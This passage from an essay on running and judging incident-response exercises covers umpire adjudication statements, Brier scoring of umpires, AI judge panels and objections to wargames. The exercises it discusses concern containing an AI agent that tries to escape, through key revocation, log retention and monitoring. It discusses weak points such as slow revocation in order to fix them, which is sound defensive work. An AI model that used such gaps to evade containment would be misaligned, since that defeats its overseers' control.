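Downes-Martin blames unreliable games partly on treating players' decisions as the main product. Epstein summarizes the remedy as keeping the reasoning behind decisions and analyzing umpires' behavior the same way as players'. An observer could sit with the umpires and note which facts they asked for, who spoke first, and whether anyone changed a number after a senior colleague disagreed. If all three umpires raise their estimates after the chief engineer sounds confident, their final agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

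Epstein also proposes that anyone who publishes results graded by an AI judge attach an "adjudication statement" with eight items. The statement adapts easily to human umpires. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for this exercise |
|---|---|
| Method | Umpires followed written rules, could depart from them with a stated reason, and could answer "not sure" |
| Who judged | Three umpires, their employers, and what each could see |
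| Rules and order | Full text of the rules, and the order in which umpires took the cases |
| Agreement between umpires | On 3 of 12 rulings, one umpire would have decided the other way |
| Share that depended on judgment | 3 of 9 steps; the company measured the other 6 |
| Independent audit | An outside reviewer checked all 12 rulings and disagreed with 2 |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | "The agent was contained" depends on 1 ruling |
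| Noise | The same umpires changed 1 of 12 rulings a month later |

The share of a result that depended on judgment can understate how much a wrong ruling matters. Epstein points out that if a judge controls 15% of a score that adds up, a different judge can change the total by at most 15%. Containment doesn't add up that way because every step has to work, so one mistaken ruling about the second key can lead to the wrong conclusion even alongside six excellent measurements.

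Epstein's own statement for the AI experiment has gaps, such as the missing human audit, and a company's first statement will probably have some too. Readers can at least use the gaps to judge how far to trust the results.

### Scoring umpires against live tests

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probabilities was. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

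Suppose the company runs ten live tests of revocation, six by day and four at night. Five of the day tests and one of the night tests succeed.

| Umpire's estimates | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 80% by day, 30% at night | (5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.16 |

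The confident umpire does worse than someone who always says 50%. The third umpire does best by knowing that the night shift is weaker, even though neither of those two estimates exactly matches the results. For anyone who gives the same estimate *p* every time, when a share *q* of the tests succeed:

Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.6, the two parts are 0.09 and 0.24. Better calibration can remove the 0.09, but reducing the 0.24 requires knowing which tests will fail. The formula also shows why the score rewards honesty, since an umpire who believes the chance is 60% gets the best expected score by saying 60%, even if the head of security would prefer a different number.

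Waiting for later tests is a problem because the company may repair a control after the ruling or test only the defenses it trusts. Umpires could avoid this by also ruling on the live steps, in sealed envelopes, before the night begins. For example, they might estimate the probability that the last request gets through before minute ten. With six live steps per test and four tests a year, each umpire would collect 24 scored rulings a year with almost no extra work.

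Those scores can expose large errors quickly. If revocation worked 90% of the time, six or fewer successes in ten tests would occur only about 1% of the time. Small differences take far longer to detect. When the true rate is 60%, an umpire who always says 70% scores worse than one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per test, while the difference on a single test has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 tests, or 16 years at 24 rulings a year, if all of them concerned similar steps.

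The company also can't score an umpire's ruling on what the real agent would have done next. An umpire who predicts revocation times well may know nothing about the agent. A good Brier score is a reason to trust the umpire on similar questions, but only a weak reason to trust them on other kinds.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

Independent estimates have the best support, because averaging them reduces the random differences between umpires, though not a bias they share. Suppose three umpires put the chance of a successful revocation at 50%, 70% and 90%, and it fails. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.52, while their average estimate of 70% scores 0.49. An average estimate never scores worse than the individual estimates do on average, but averaging adds nothing if the umpires copy each other.

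Research on forecasting suggests the same. Robert Clemen concluded in a 1989 review that combining several forecasts can substantially improve accuracy. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that training in probability and working in teams improved forecasters' Brier scores. Events later settled the questions those forecasters answered. Umpires rarely get that kind of feedback, but sealed rulings on live steps would give them some.

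Epstein cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller AI models from different developers judged with less bias than one large model and agreed more closely with people. A 2026 paper by Acharya and colleagues shows that one badly failing judge can shift a panel's average arbitrarily far, which is a reason to prefer the median. However, the median lacks the average's mathematical guarantee. Organizers who record every estimate can compare both.

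Epstein's own experiment supports written rules only as a way to make AI judges more consistent, since a consistently wrong rulebook would have done equally well.

The 2025 expert survey by Wallace and colleagues, which Epstein co-wrote, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Sixteen experts on crisis exercises reached consensus on 29 of 40 design features. They put clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing first, and did not endorse realism as essential. Their advice is useful for training people, but the survey measures expert agreement, not whether exercises designed that way predict real performance. The experts' view of realism also fits poorly with a test of revocation, which depends on a realistic key.

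The case for assumption logs, impartial umpires, rotation and outside review rests on practitioners' experience, much of it published without peer review, as Epstein notes. The advice is plausible and mostly cheap to follow. A company that keeps Brier scores could test some of it, for instance by comparing umpires who own part of the plan with umpires who don't.

### Objections

Live tests disrupt work, and in this one several people lose half a night's sleep. The design limits the damage by using a fake store, a test key and a short internal withdrawal, and a daytime rehearsal can catch an engineer who is about to revoke the wrong key. Frequent tests may also lead staff to dismiss a real alert as another drill, so they should treat every alert as real until they call an organizer on a number they already have and confirm that it is a drill. Withdrawing the model from all customers would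 still do too much harm, so the umpires judge that step instead.

Harsh rulings may lead participants to stop volunteering or start arguing with the umpires. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept defeat if they understand why they lost, but could not trace it to a published source and has not tested it. A timestamp on the last accepted request is at least easier to accept than an umpire's opinion. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest keeping a game as close as possible to what its sponsor already believes, without letting those beliefs drive the design or the rulings. This may help the sponsor listen, but it is hard to do when the sponsor believes the plan works.

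Publishing failures could help attackers, particularly if the report names a slow control that the company has not fixed. The company can fix the control first, give the details to an outside reviewer, and publish the adjudication statement with overall results. Similarly, when the EU code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety documents, it lets them remove material that would undermine their defenses. Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, so the reviewer should see what they removed.

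Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, makes the more basic objection that advice about future AI incidents is either wrong, because they are very hard to foresee years ahead, or right but useless, because responders will by then have much better evidence. Valentine's example is a January 2024 essay on what to do after catching an AI trying to escape, in which Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris recommended questioning the model and running improved monitoring over old logs. Valentine calls the essay remarkably prescient, but doubts that investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed it to think of such steps.

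This is a strong objection to exercises that mainly produce advice for future responders. It applies to much of what umpires might say about the agent's next move. But Valentine makes an exception for wargames that inform present decisions, and most of the live steps do inform them. If the test key still works after 55 minutes, the company can make its keys expire sooner, starting this week.

Valentine's second case also assumes that the better evidence will exist when responders need it. The EU code warns that information about an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns what happened. Responders cannot run better monitoring over old logs if the company deleted them after two weeks. Fetching the logs from a random hour three weeks ago would reveal this while there is still time to change the retention setting.

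Organizers can use Valentine's distinction to choose questions for the exercise by asking which decision each one could change this month. For example, they can ask how long the company keeps its logs and leave out what a far more capable agent might want in 2030.
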